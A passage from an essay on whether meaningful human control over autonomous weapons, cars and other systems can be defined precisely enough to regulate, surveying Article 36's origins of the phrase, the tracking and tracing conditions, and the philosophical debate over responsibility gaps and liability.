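# Can Meaningful Human Control Be Specified Precisely Enough to Regulate Autonomous Systems?

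## What meaningful human control means and what a regulation needs

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough control over an autonomous system, and the right kind of control, to be responsible for what it does. An autonomous system is a machine that carries out its task without further direction once someone has started it, such as a weapon that selects its own targets, a self-driving car, or a software agent that works through a list of errands. The phrase comes from arms control, where a campaign group introduced it in 2013. Engineers and philosophers have since applied it to cars, surgical robots and many other systems. Few people object to the requirement, but people still disagree about whether anyone can define it precisely enough for a regulator to tell a manufacturer, a driver or an army that they have failed to meet it.

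### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a short paper on inconsistent British policy by Article 36, a British campaign group that works on law and policy to limit the harm that weapons do. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier the Ministry of Defence had taken a different position in a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. It described an aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire on its own sensor data without asking anyone. It considered this "entirely legal", provided that the controlling system could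 properly assess the principles of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict.

A government could arguably build that aircraft and still claim to have kept the minister's promise. As Article 36 pointed out, nobody expects even a fully autonomous weapon to operate without a human setting some parameters for its mission, so a bare promise of "human control" excludes very little. The group therefore asked for meaningful human control *over individual attacks*, and listed three minimum requirements:

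- The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason why the system has proposed a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects.
- A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Article 36 published the paper on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and titled its press release *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). That November in Geneva, Human Rights Watch (2013) told the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, that there should always be meaningful human control "over targeting and kill decisions". By May 2014, when the CCW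 held its first expert meeting on autonomous weapons, many states were welcoming the concept as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more work on it, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

UNIDIR also noticed that people had started to drop the last three words of "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which left unclear what humans should control. It could be the weapon system as a whole, its critical functions (finding, tracking, selecting and attacking targets), or each attack, and these are quite different demands. Article 36 (2016) later explained that it had insisted on attacks because IHL requires commanders to make a legal judgement about each one. If "an attack" could mean whatever a machine does across a wide area over a long time, a single human judgement at the outset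 would satisfy the law but determine almost nothing about whom the machine then strikes.

Article 36 never claimed that the word "meaningful" settles anything. The group started from two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a human who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding what is going on, is not really exercising control. The adjective marks a threshold somewhere above that second case. "Appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would have marked the same threshold and left it just as undefined. The group has been consistent about this. By November 2024, the draft before the states in Geneva called for "context-appropriate human control and judgement". In its comments on the *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, Article 36 did not object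 to the new adjective, but complained that the draft contained no clear duty on users to understand the weapon and its likely effects.

### Why a human "in the loop" is not enough

Engineers and soldiers say that a human is "in the loop" when the system cannot complete its task until a person acts, and "on the loop" when the person watches and can step in. A regulator might like to require only that a human be in or on the loop, because it is easy to check whether someone is sitting at the console.

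*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the standard reason why having a person in the loop is not enough. In its example, a person sits in a room and presses a button every time a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person is fully in the loop, since the weapon can't fire without the press, but knows nothing about the target or the surroundings and so has no basis for holding back. Horowitz and Scharre credit the example to the philosopher Peter Asaro and note that Article 36 had used something similar. A version appears in Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for the delegates in Geneva.

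Acting on a machine's cue does not by itself mean that a person lacks control. Horowitz and Scharre compare the button-presser with a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. Everything the pilot learns about the target comes from sensors and computers, the decision may take seconds, and a computer then steers the missile. They still count the pilot as in control, because the pilot combines the sensor readings with other knowledge about the weapon, the possible targets and the situation, and judges whether this shot is lawful and appropriate. It is hard to write a regulation that separates the two cases because they look alike from outside, with a person pressing a button after a signal appears.

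A definition of meaningful human control can also demand too much. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who favour a ban, proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre answer that soldiers have fought without perfect awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and that projectiles as simple as a thrown stone cannot be recalled. They add that at least 30 countries have defensive systems that shoot down incoming rockets and missiles without a person approving each target. People decide when to switch these systems on, set their rules of engagement and supervise them. A definition that ruled out all of these practices would fail to identify whatever is new about autonomy, and states would not adopt it.

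Their own proposal falls in between. It requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons; that they have sufficient information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully; and that the weapon is designed and tested, and the operators properly trained, so that they can control it effectively. This definition excludes the light bulb case and includes the pilot's, as it should. But someone would still have to decide what "informed", "sufficient" and "properly trained" mean for a given weapon.

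A person in the loop can lack control for reasons other than ignorance. They may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally. They may have the information but be unable to respond to it in the circumstances, or they may misjudge what the machine can do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, stresses the case of people who supervise systems that work much faster and at a much larger scale than they can.

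### A theory to derive rules from

By 2018, the phrase "meaningful human control" had a good deal of support and several lists of requirements. But in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, argued that it had no theory. In their view, policy-makers and designers had no detailed account of what meaningful human control is, and so could not know which legal regulations and design guidelines follow from it. There was therefore no good way to choose between, say, those who want a human decision shortly before every attack and those who think careful planning beforehand is enough.

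They started from the debate about free will. In a 1998 book, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what sort of control a person needs over an action to be morally responsible for it. Their answer was guidance control, which has two conditions. First, the person's way of deciding must respond to reasons. If there were a strong reason to do otherwise, the person would, in a fair range of circumstances, recognise it and act on it. Second, the way of deciding must be the person's own. A man whose severe fear of open spaces stops him from going out to help someone he sees in the street fails the first condition. A victim of brainwashing fails the second. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly adopted that way of deciding and is still responsible for the result.

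The coin shows why the theory suits machines. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, meaning that they think people can be responsible for their actions even if ordinary causes fully explain them. If responsibility instead depended on some special human power of choice at every step, handing any step to a machine might be enough to end it. On the compatibilist view it need not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act, and ask of the whole arrangement what Fischer and Ravizza ask of a single mind. They arrive at two conditions, both of which they regard as necessary:

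- **The tracking condition:** the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts of its environment.
- **The tracing condition:** the system's behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

For the weapon wired to the light bulb, the account shifts the focus from the person in the chair to two questions. The first is whether the weapon would have held its fire if there had been good reason to. The second is whether anyone, in that room or earlier in the chain of design and use, understood what the weapon could do and knew that others could rightly blame them for it.

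Neither condition mentions weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven sketched how the conditions would apply to self-driving cars, arguing that road accidents and medical mistakes threaten life and limb as much as military operations do. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, then worked on the tracking condition for cars that switch between human and automated driving, such as those with Tesla's Autopilot. Kozlovski's list of later applications includes surgical robots, diagnostic algorithms, smart homes and military drones. More applications followed. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts both conditions to scientific research, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) deals with partially automated driving, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic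 AI* (2026) deals with AI agents.

The idea of meaningful human control can be used in many fields partly because its defenders deliberately keep it loose. According to Kozlovski, the framework leaves open how well the person in the tracing condition must understand the system, so that each field can decide for itself. One field might require only knowledge of how the system usually behaves, while another might require an expert's grasp of its inner logic. Leaving this open is reasonable for a framework, but regulators are among those who would have to decide.

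### Five questions for an enforceable requirement

An enforceable requirement has to settle five things: whom it binds, what it requires, how to observe compliance, what counts as enough, and who checks. Two familiar traffic duties show how differently laws can settle them.

| | A speed limit of 50 km/h | "Drive with reasonable care" |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The driver | The driver |
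| What must be the case? | The car travels at 50 km/h or less | The driver takes the care that a sensible driver would take in those conditions |
| How can anyone observe it? | A camera or radar gun measures the speed | Witnesses, video, skid marks and damage, mostly after something has gone wrong |
| What counts as enough? | The figure on the sign | A court decides, given the road, the weather and the traffic |
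| Who checks? | The police, and a court if the driver disputes the reading | The police, insurers and courts |

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as the duty of care. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the difference as one of timing: a rule settles what the law allows before people act, and a standard leaves that to be decided afterwards in each case.

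A clear rule can give the wrong result in particular cases. A driver who does 55 on an empty, dry road at dawn breaks the speed limit, while one who does 48 past a school in fog does not. The duty of reasonable care handles both drivers sensibly but gives them much less guidance in advance. Courts enforce it nonetheless. Under that duty, the answer to the fourth question is the name of whoever will decide, which works tolerably well because judges can consult a long line of earlier cases and most of them drive. So a vague word in a requirement on human control need not make it unenforceable, though how much vagueness is workable there is disputed.

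The three requirements that Article 36 listed in 2013 are a useful first test. The requirement for a positive action by a human operator answers most of the questions. It binds whoever fields the weapon, one deliberate press satisfies it, and a log of the controls would show whether the press took place. It only leaves out who checks. But the person with the light bulb complies with it perfectly. That person lacks the "adequate" information of the first requirement, which is much harder to observe. A log can show what was on the screen, but not what the operator took in or whether that was enough to judge the attack.

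Limits on time and place look more promising, because a regulation can use measurable durations and areas to define what counts as enough. The sensor-fused weapons that Article 36 described to the delegates in 2013 work under such limits. A commander positions the search area shortly before launch, and the weapon strikes the first object in it that matches a programmed profile, such as the heat of a vehicle's engine. But the vehicle could be a school bus, so the commander still has to know what else is in the area. These limits, too, can be hard to verify. UNIDIR asked how anyone would confirm that a weapon beyond the reach of communications had stopped operating autonomously when its time was up.

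Tracking and tracing leave more of the five questions open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a system respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", but they do not specify who must demonstrate this, to whom, or by what observation. They also say that the relevant people, the relevant reasons and the sufficient degree of response vary with the context. The tracing condition requires at least one suitable person among those who design, program, operate and deploy the system. If there is no such person, a regulator can conclude that something is wrong, but not which of these people had the duty to prevent it.

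## Responsibility gaps: the argument for requiring human control, and its critics

Article 36 wanted the people who carry out an attack to be accountable for it, and the tracing condition requires someone who can answer for what a system does. Both reflect the worry that a system might cause serious harm for which someone ought to be responsible but nobody fairly can be. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. If autonomous systems create such gaps, that is a strong reason to require human control. If they don't, or if the gaps are harmless, a regulator needs some other reason to require it, which may well support different duties.

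### Matthias on machines that learn

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004), which starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible otherwise. The operating manual marks the boundary because it transfers control to the operator by describing what the machine will do. The same applies to a candle, though its manual is unwritten. People who burn their house down with an ordinary candle are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

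A manual cannot list everything a learning machine will do. One of Matthias's examples is an office tower's lift system that adapts to traffic by trial and error. It might learn to keep idle lifts at a floor hosting a conference, and it must unlearn the habit when the conference ends. Suppose it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer did not write the rule that caused this and could not have predicted it. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

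The argument runs like this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules by which it acts, and its surroundings shape the changes.
3. Its manufacturer and programmer therefore cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
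4. Often the operator cannot control it either, because the machine has better information than any supervisor or works too fast for one.
5. So there is a growing class of machine actions for which it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias thought that society could no longer do without these machines, so he did not want to ban them. He thought moral practice and legislation would have to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

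In one footnote, he concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts without a proper warning, but calls this a different point. In another, he admits that a manufacturer can predict the machine's behaviour statistically, for instance that 97% of lifts will run within 1% of their best performance, but he dismisses this because it doesn't rule out error in a particular case. Several of the critics build on these two points, arguing that people can be responsible for putting a machine into use and that they can control a risk without controlling each outcome.

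### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should stand trial if an autonomous aircraft commits a war crime. In his example, the aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It does so for bad reasons, such as avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners or frightening the soldiers looking on, and not because of a targeting error.

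1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it, and for civilian deaths in particular.
2. The programmers cannot fairly bear it. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, an autonomous system can by its nature make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, much as grown children do things that their parents never taught them.
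3. The commander cannot fairly bear it. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does but do not determine it.
4. The machine cannot bear it. Responsibility makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer in a way that moves us.
5. So nobody can fairly bear responsibility for what such a weapon does, and it is wrong to use it.

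Sparrow supports the first premise by appealing to respect. He argues that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, we "treat our enemy like vermin", and their families never learn who killed them or why. He allows for accidents, but objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible.

The third premise is the most important, and it rests on more than unpredictability. An artillery officer cannot predict where every shell will land, yet we still hold the officer responsible for firing. Sparrow accepts that weapons of his own day were like artillery in this respect. He worries about a future machine with enough autonomy that its commander no longer controls it, but not enough to deserve blame itself. He compares it to a child soldier. We could blame the commander anyway, but we would then be punishing someone for what they did not control. In his view, using such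 weapons is therefore unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a while. But armies would be under pressure to drop the requirement, since a weapon that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't, and an enemy can attack the communication link. A version of the problem also remains when a pilot makes the final decision but relies on a computer to tell friend from foe. So the argument is a reason to want human control, but it also suggests that having a person give final approval may not be enough. The argument has had influence outside philosophy too. Human Rights Watch credited it in *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report calling for a ban.

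### Four gaps

Matthias and Sparrow write about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that "responsibility" covers at least four things, and that AI can create a gap in each.

- A culpability gap exists when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. An automated car might crash after a driver, a carmaker, two software companies, a standards agency and a licensing authority have all had a hand in how it drives, and none of them could have foreseen or prevented the crash.
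- A moral accountability gap exists when people can no longer explain their actions to one another. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to tell the patient what it is based on.
- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from the state. Software moves discretion from the official at the counter to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private firms. Some American states used private systems to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain the mistakes.
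- An active responsibility gap exists when people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. A manager may sincerely believe that the effects of a product on people's privacy are somebody else's job. A soldier may know the law but have too little training with a new weapon to comply with it.

Matthias and Sparrow described only the first gap. None of the four requires a machine that learns or is especially intelligent. Large bureaucracies have long produced harms to which many people contributed a little and for which nobody was clearly to blame, a pattern that political theorists call the problem of many hands. The list is most useful to a regulator because the last three gaps concern duties to explain or to prevent, which a law can impose in advance without first settling whom it would be fair to blame when something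 goes wrong.

### Must someone be to blame for every death?

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) attack Sparrow's argument in two places. They first reject the comparison with child soldiers, and with it the third premise. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, abducted children and armed them, and Simpson and Müller hold that he and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the people those children killed. They argue that giving a dangerous tool to someone who lacks the competence to use it is at the very least negligent, even if the recipient is nearly competent, and that the same is true of a commander who sends out a nearly autonomous weapon.

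They also dispute the first premise, that someone must be responsible for every death, by drawing an analogy with engineering. A bridge has what they call a tolerance level, which is how reliable it ought to be given what it costs to build and how bad a failure would be. If it collapses because an engineer used too much sand in the concrete, or because a driver took a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit, that person is to blame. But if everyone did their job and the bridge falls in a once-in-300-years flood, nobody is to blame, because a bridge strong enough to survive would have used resources that were better spent elsewhere. A weapon could have a tolerance level as well. If it were permissible to use a robot that attacked one civilian for every hundred combatants (their illustration), nobody would be to blame for those civilians, provided that the makers had built the robot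 to the standard and the army had used it within its limits.

Simpson and Müller recognize that a low average risk is not enough to justify using killer robots. They imagine 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 would be expected to die. One policy would cut the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them and raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Expected deaths would fall to 11, but the million people put at greater risk could reasonably object. Another policy would remove the risk entirely for 10 million people and halve it for the rest, with 10 expected deaths. This is unequal, but it leaves everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller think killer robots could be like the second policy, because the soldiers of the country with robots would face no risk and the civilians on the other side would face less risk than they would from human soldiers.

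They therefore require that robots put civilians at less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as is technologically feasible. They favor regulating these weapons over banning them, and argue that governments have a duty to set the tolerance level and to license weapons only after thorough testing.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what needs proof. We know how to set a standard of care for bridges, but lawyers are still arguing about whether we can set one for systems that behave unpredictably and have many makers. They also fear that "as low as technologically feasible" leaves the decision to engineers, who may honestly believe that they did all anyone could ask. They note that courts judging medical negligence have been moving away from relying on the profession's own opinion of what is reasonable.

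The second complaint is only partly fair, since Simpson and Müller have public authorities set the threshold. The first is a real difficulty, but it concerns how to set the threshold and gives no reason to return to the premise that someone must be to blame for every death. Anyone who keeps that premise for weapons has to explain why it does not apply to bridges and medicines, and Sparrow would have to answer that killing people on purpose is different.

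### What the commander controls

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) grants for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control and that a responsibility gap would be bad. He disputes only the claim that the commander lacks control. On his definition, a person controls whether an outcome occurs if they can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs if they give it and does not occur if they don't.

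Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a region, and it mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them. The commander does not control that particular bombing, since in many similar situations the same order would not have led to it. But the commander does control the *risk* of such a bombing, because the risk exists only if the drone flies. Himmelreich considers this control enough to partly ground the commander's responsibility. On this view, the commander is responsible for acting on the statistical knowledge that Matthias brushed aside in a footnote.

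Himmelreich's argument applies only if the commander had a real choice between deploying the weapon and doing something without that risk, and he sets aside the question of what the commander must know. Sparrow would also object that the argument treats a "smart" weapon like a stray shell, which is odd if the weapon's selling point is that it can pick the right target. I think the more serious limit is that the commander may not be blameworthy for running a small and well-understood risk for a good military reason. Himmelreich accepts that responsibility need not involve blame and may consist in having to explain oneself and perhaps apologise, so his argument identifies someone who must answer for the bombing, but not always someone who is to blame for it.

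A different way to keep the commander responsible is to ask for consent. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for a machine's actions in advance. The officer's consent weakens the complaint that blaming them is unfair, but it gives them no control over the weapon, and a junior officer may not feel free to refuse. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an essay from the technology-ethics institute IEET, points out that the law has long dealt with similar cases through doctrines on directing other people's acts, which the philosophers' debate often leaves out.

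### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

Some philosophers think the whole problem comes from too narrow an idea of responsibility. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, counts Daniel Tigard among those who deny that technology creates responsibility gaps. Tigard rejects the assumption behind Matthias's first premise, that responsibility is a fixed status which a person either has or lacks. He regards responsibility as a flexible set of practices that people can extend to new kinds of machine.

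In an example from Kozlovski, a personnel manager named Herbert rejects a job applicant named April because an accredited hiring system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe that it isn't. Calling him responsible could mean that he deserves blame, that he owes April an explanation, or that the decision reflects his own values. Blame seems wrong, since he could not have known about the bias. Yet the decision was his, and April can reasonably demand an explanation from him. This supports Tigard's claim that responsibility doesn't vanish all at once. But if the system's output includes no reasons, Herbert cannot tell April why it ranked her low, and more flexible practices won't supply that information.

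People have long disagreed about how much blame matters. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the disagreement to the question of how far responsibility depends on what philosophers call reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. If being responsible just means being a proper target for resentment, a harm without such a target will look like a serious gap. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* examines these attitudes from the perspective of victims, who have to make sense of what a machine did to them.

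Peter Königs asks defenders of the responsibility gap to explain more fully when it arises and why anyone should worry about it. He argues that neither its likely consequences nor the rules of just war give much cause for concern. If he is right, the conclusions of Matthias and Sparrow are less troubling even if their other premises hold. The best reply is probably the list of consequences in Santoni de Sio and Mecacci: people who can expect a valid excuse have less incentive to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and angry people with no proper target may look for a scapegoat. The last point draws on John Danaher's earlier warning of a "retribution gap" between the wish to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves it. These are claims about how people will behave, and other measures might prevent some of the harm, so they are a weaker objection to Königs than a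 proof that gaps are wrong in themselves would be.

Danaher later argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome because some choices are tragic. In a tragic choice, such as deciding which of two patients gets the only ventilator, someone has a legitimate complaint whatever is decided, and the person who chooses has to live with it. People cope by pretending that the choice was easy, by accepting the burden, or by passing it to someone else. A machine could make the choice without suffering from it, but we get that benefit only if we accept that nobody is to blame afterwards.

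*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from DKI APCSS, a US defence education institute in Hawaii, warns against this relief in war. It describes AI as a possible "moral car wash" that lets leaders see violence as "technically authorized rather than personally owned". The chapter rejects both a general ban on military AI and the idea that legal compliance can replace judgement, and calls on commanders to reassert their own responsibility. This position is closer to Danaher's than it sounds, because he claims only that *some* gaps are good. But the burden he would like to lift from a doctor is one that a commander arguably ought to feel, because it may make the commander slower to kill.

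### The control gap

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp think both sides have been arguing about the wrong thing. In *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp 2023), they deny that there are any responsibility gaps. In *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024), they develop the argument by defining a gap strictly, as a case where a machine does something for which blame is fitting but no human can be blamed for it.

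On their account, an agent deserves blame only if it can respond to moral reasons, caused the harm, and knew or should have known that it was doing wrong. Today's machines can't respond to moral reasons, so when one does harm, either the harm was an accident and nobody is to blame, or some person is indirectly to blame. A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of the crash but could have stayed sober. Similarly, a designer, manufacturer or regulator could have acted earlier to prevent what the machine did. This makes Matthias's "different point" about selling lifts without a warning central to the argument.

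What remains is a problem about risk. A machine may steer a car or aim a weapon, and so have causal control over matters of life and death, without the ability to recognise and act on moral reasons. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the mismatch a control gap. It exists before anyone gets hurt, and whether or not anyone would be to blame. They propose a "duty of moral control", a duty to close such gaps until the risk is within acceptable moral limits, and list four ways to do it:

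- build machines that are themselves moral agents;
- give people meaningful human control;
- use safety engineering;
- use social control.

This gives human control a much smaller role, as one means among several. If a barrier, a speed restriction or a better sensor makes a machine safe enough, it is not obvious why a person should supervise it as well. But the requirement no longer depends on the disputed premises about blame. Veluwenkamp had already written in 2022 that meaningful human control is needed even if there are no responsibility gaps, to ensure that the *right* person has the control that responsibility requires. Kozlovski reports that the tracking and tracing framework is likewise neutral on whether gaps are possible.

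Those who deny responsibility gaps may disagree with Sparrow less than it appears. A weapon might pass every reasonable test and still kill a family when a careful commander uses it within its limits. Sparrow would see a responsibility gap here if the weapon really chose its own targets, Simpson and Müller would see deaths for which nobody is blameworthy, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would see an accident. All of them can agree on the facts and that nobody deserves blame. They differ on whether it was wrong to use a weapon that can cause such deaths. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, now calls the concept defective and would replace it with two others. An "epistemic responsibility gap" concerns what we can know about who is responsible, while a "control misalignment" concerns who has control. The distinction is useful to regulators because better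 records might fix the first problem but would do little for the second.

### Does strict liability close the gap?

Under strict liability, someone must pay for a harm even if they were not at fault. This seems to be an easy answer to Matthias. He says early on that he will not usually separate moral from legal responsibility, but strict liability shows that someone can be legally responsible without being morally responsible, since a legislature can decide that the owner of the lift pays. Matthias mentions that insurance and taxes spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Others have suggested a compulsory tax or insurance for the users of self-driving cars.

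Strict liability ensures that someone compensates victims, but it leaves the culpability gap open. Simpson and Müller give the example of a company that sells a malaria drug which causes hallucinations in a small share of patients. The company may owe those patients money even though it was right to sell the drug, so its liability doesn't establish that it is to blame.

Making companies pay for every failure can also help prevent failures, since it gives them a reason to avoid failures and may lead them to abandon projects they cannot make safe enough. Simpson and Müller concede in a note that this incentive might be a good reason for the law to hold weapons to a stricter standard than morality demands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are more doubtful. Liability usually begins when someone can prove harm, so a firm that takes reckless risks and gets lucky pays nothing, and a very rich firm may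 treat the payments as a cost of doing business. They call the belief that new liability rules could solve the problem alone "legal solutionism", and they extend the warning to the proposal to make robots legal persons, which the European Parliament discussed in 2017.

Strict liability may even be unhelpful for the two accountability gaps. A victim who does not have to prove fault can win without finding out what went wrong, and the company can pay without explaining. The grieving relatives Sparrow describes want to know who killed their family member and why, and they could receive compensation without learning either.

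Strict liability does not carry over to criminal law either. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, it needs only a simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A state that tried to convict a commander who did not meet these conditions would be acting unfairly, and would probably struggle to get the conviction.

### What a regulator can still require

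The positions lead to rather different rules.

| Position | What a regulator should require |
|---|---|
| Matthias | Some new legal or moral arrangement for harms that nobody controls |
| Sparrow | No weapons that choose their own targets in a way that leaves nobody fairly responsible |
| Simpson and Müller | A public reliability threshold for each type of system, with testing and a licence before use |
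| Himmelreich | A commander with a real choice whether to deploy, who answers for the risk |
| Champagne and Tonkens | A senior person who accepts responsibility in advance |
| Tigard | Ways of demanding answers that fit new kinds of machine |
| Königs | No special duty to keep somebody available for blame |
| Danaher | Permission to delegate some tragic choices |
| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks | Risk within acceptable limits, through human control or by other means |
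| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | Duties to explain, to train people and to prevent harm, as well as compensation |

Most of these duties still apply if there are no responsibility gaps. Makers must test their systems, and users must stay within the tested limits. Public bodies must give citizens reasons for their decisions, and someone must compensate victims. Even a duty to name the person who decides on deployment makes sense, since we can only blame someone indirectly, for an earlier choice, if we can find out who made it.

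If the critics are right, regulators have no good reason to require a person in the loop just so that there is someone to blame. If the concern is risk, a human supervisor is justified only by making the system safer. A regulator who found that supervisors of a certain machine did not make it safer would have to drop the requirement or redesign the job. On Sparrow's view, by contrast, a low accident rate would not be enough to justify a weapon if nobody could fairly be held responsible for its killings.

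Risk is an attractive standard because a regulator can put a number on it, which would settle what counts as enough, but someone has to measure it. Simpson and Müller's first condition compares the danger to civilians from robots with the danger from human soldiers. When they wrote, the roboticist Ronald Arkin expected robots to do better than soldiers, while his colleague Noel Sharkey expected them to do worse. A single wrongful strike would not show who was right, just as one hallucinating patient does not show that a malaria drug fails its standard. The regulator would need records of many attacks by both soldiers and machines, and would have to get them from the armies that carried out the attacks.

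## The tracking condition: whose reasons must the system respond to?

The tracking condition requires that a system would have acted differently if there had been good reason to. A regulator concerned only with risk can compare accident figures, but a good record does not show that a system meets this condition. The system may have been lucky, or it may not yet have encountered the situation it handles badly. To apply the condition, an inspector has to know what responding to a reason involves and whose reasons count.

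### From one mind to a whole system

Fischer and Ravizza divide a person's responsiveness to reasons into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on them. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain receptivity with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. A receptive buyer, using the same way of deciding, would see a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy. But if the same buyer saw nothing wrong with a price of $6 million, it would be hard to believe that they respond to prices at all. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require that the cases in which a person recognises reasons form an understandable pattern. Some of the reasons must also be moral.

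Reactivity is easier to satisfy. It takes only one possible case in which the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise because of it. Fischer and Ravizza accept one case as enough because they think a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any.

Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, uses these imagined cases only to describe a disposition of the process that actually led to the action. They don't show that the buyer was free to walk away. The process can have this disposition just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

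Both conditions have critics. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who recognises everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them, and who slaps you to amuse a friend. He seems to satisfy both conditions, because his general pattern of recognition is good and he can refrain from slapping other people because it would hurt them. Yet he could not have recognised your pain as a reason not to slap you. If Fischer and Ravizza reply that such an odd pattern is not understandable, they also have to excuse Tony for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that a person must at least be able to recognise the reason that is actually present. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) reports that the philosopher Alfred Mele considers the weak version of the reactivity condition inadequate.

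Tony's case is realistic for machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a 2016 crash in which a car in autonomous mode hit a large white truck that its software had classified as a piece of the sky, and the driver died. The car may well have recognised nearly every other truck it encountered, so an inspector who applied the original conditions might have approved it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven move from people to machines by counting people and devices together as one mechanism, and they use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain how such a mechanism responds to the world. Nozick held that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Suppose a tennis fan sees Federer win match point at Wimbledon on television and concludes that he is this year's champion. The belief is true, but the broadcaster was showing last year's final because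 rain had stopped play. The fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost this year, and so does not know it. Software can also be right by accident. In another of their examples, a classifier sorts photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but only by detecting snow in the background, so it would label a husky in the snow a wolf.

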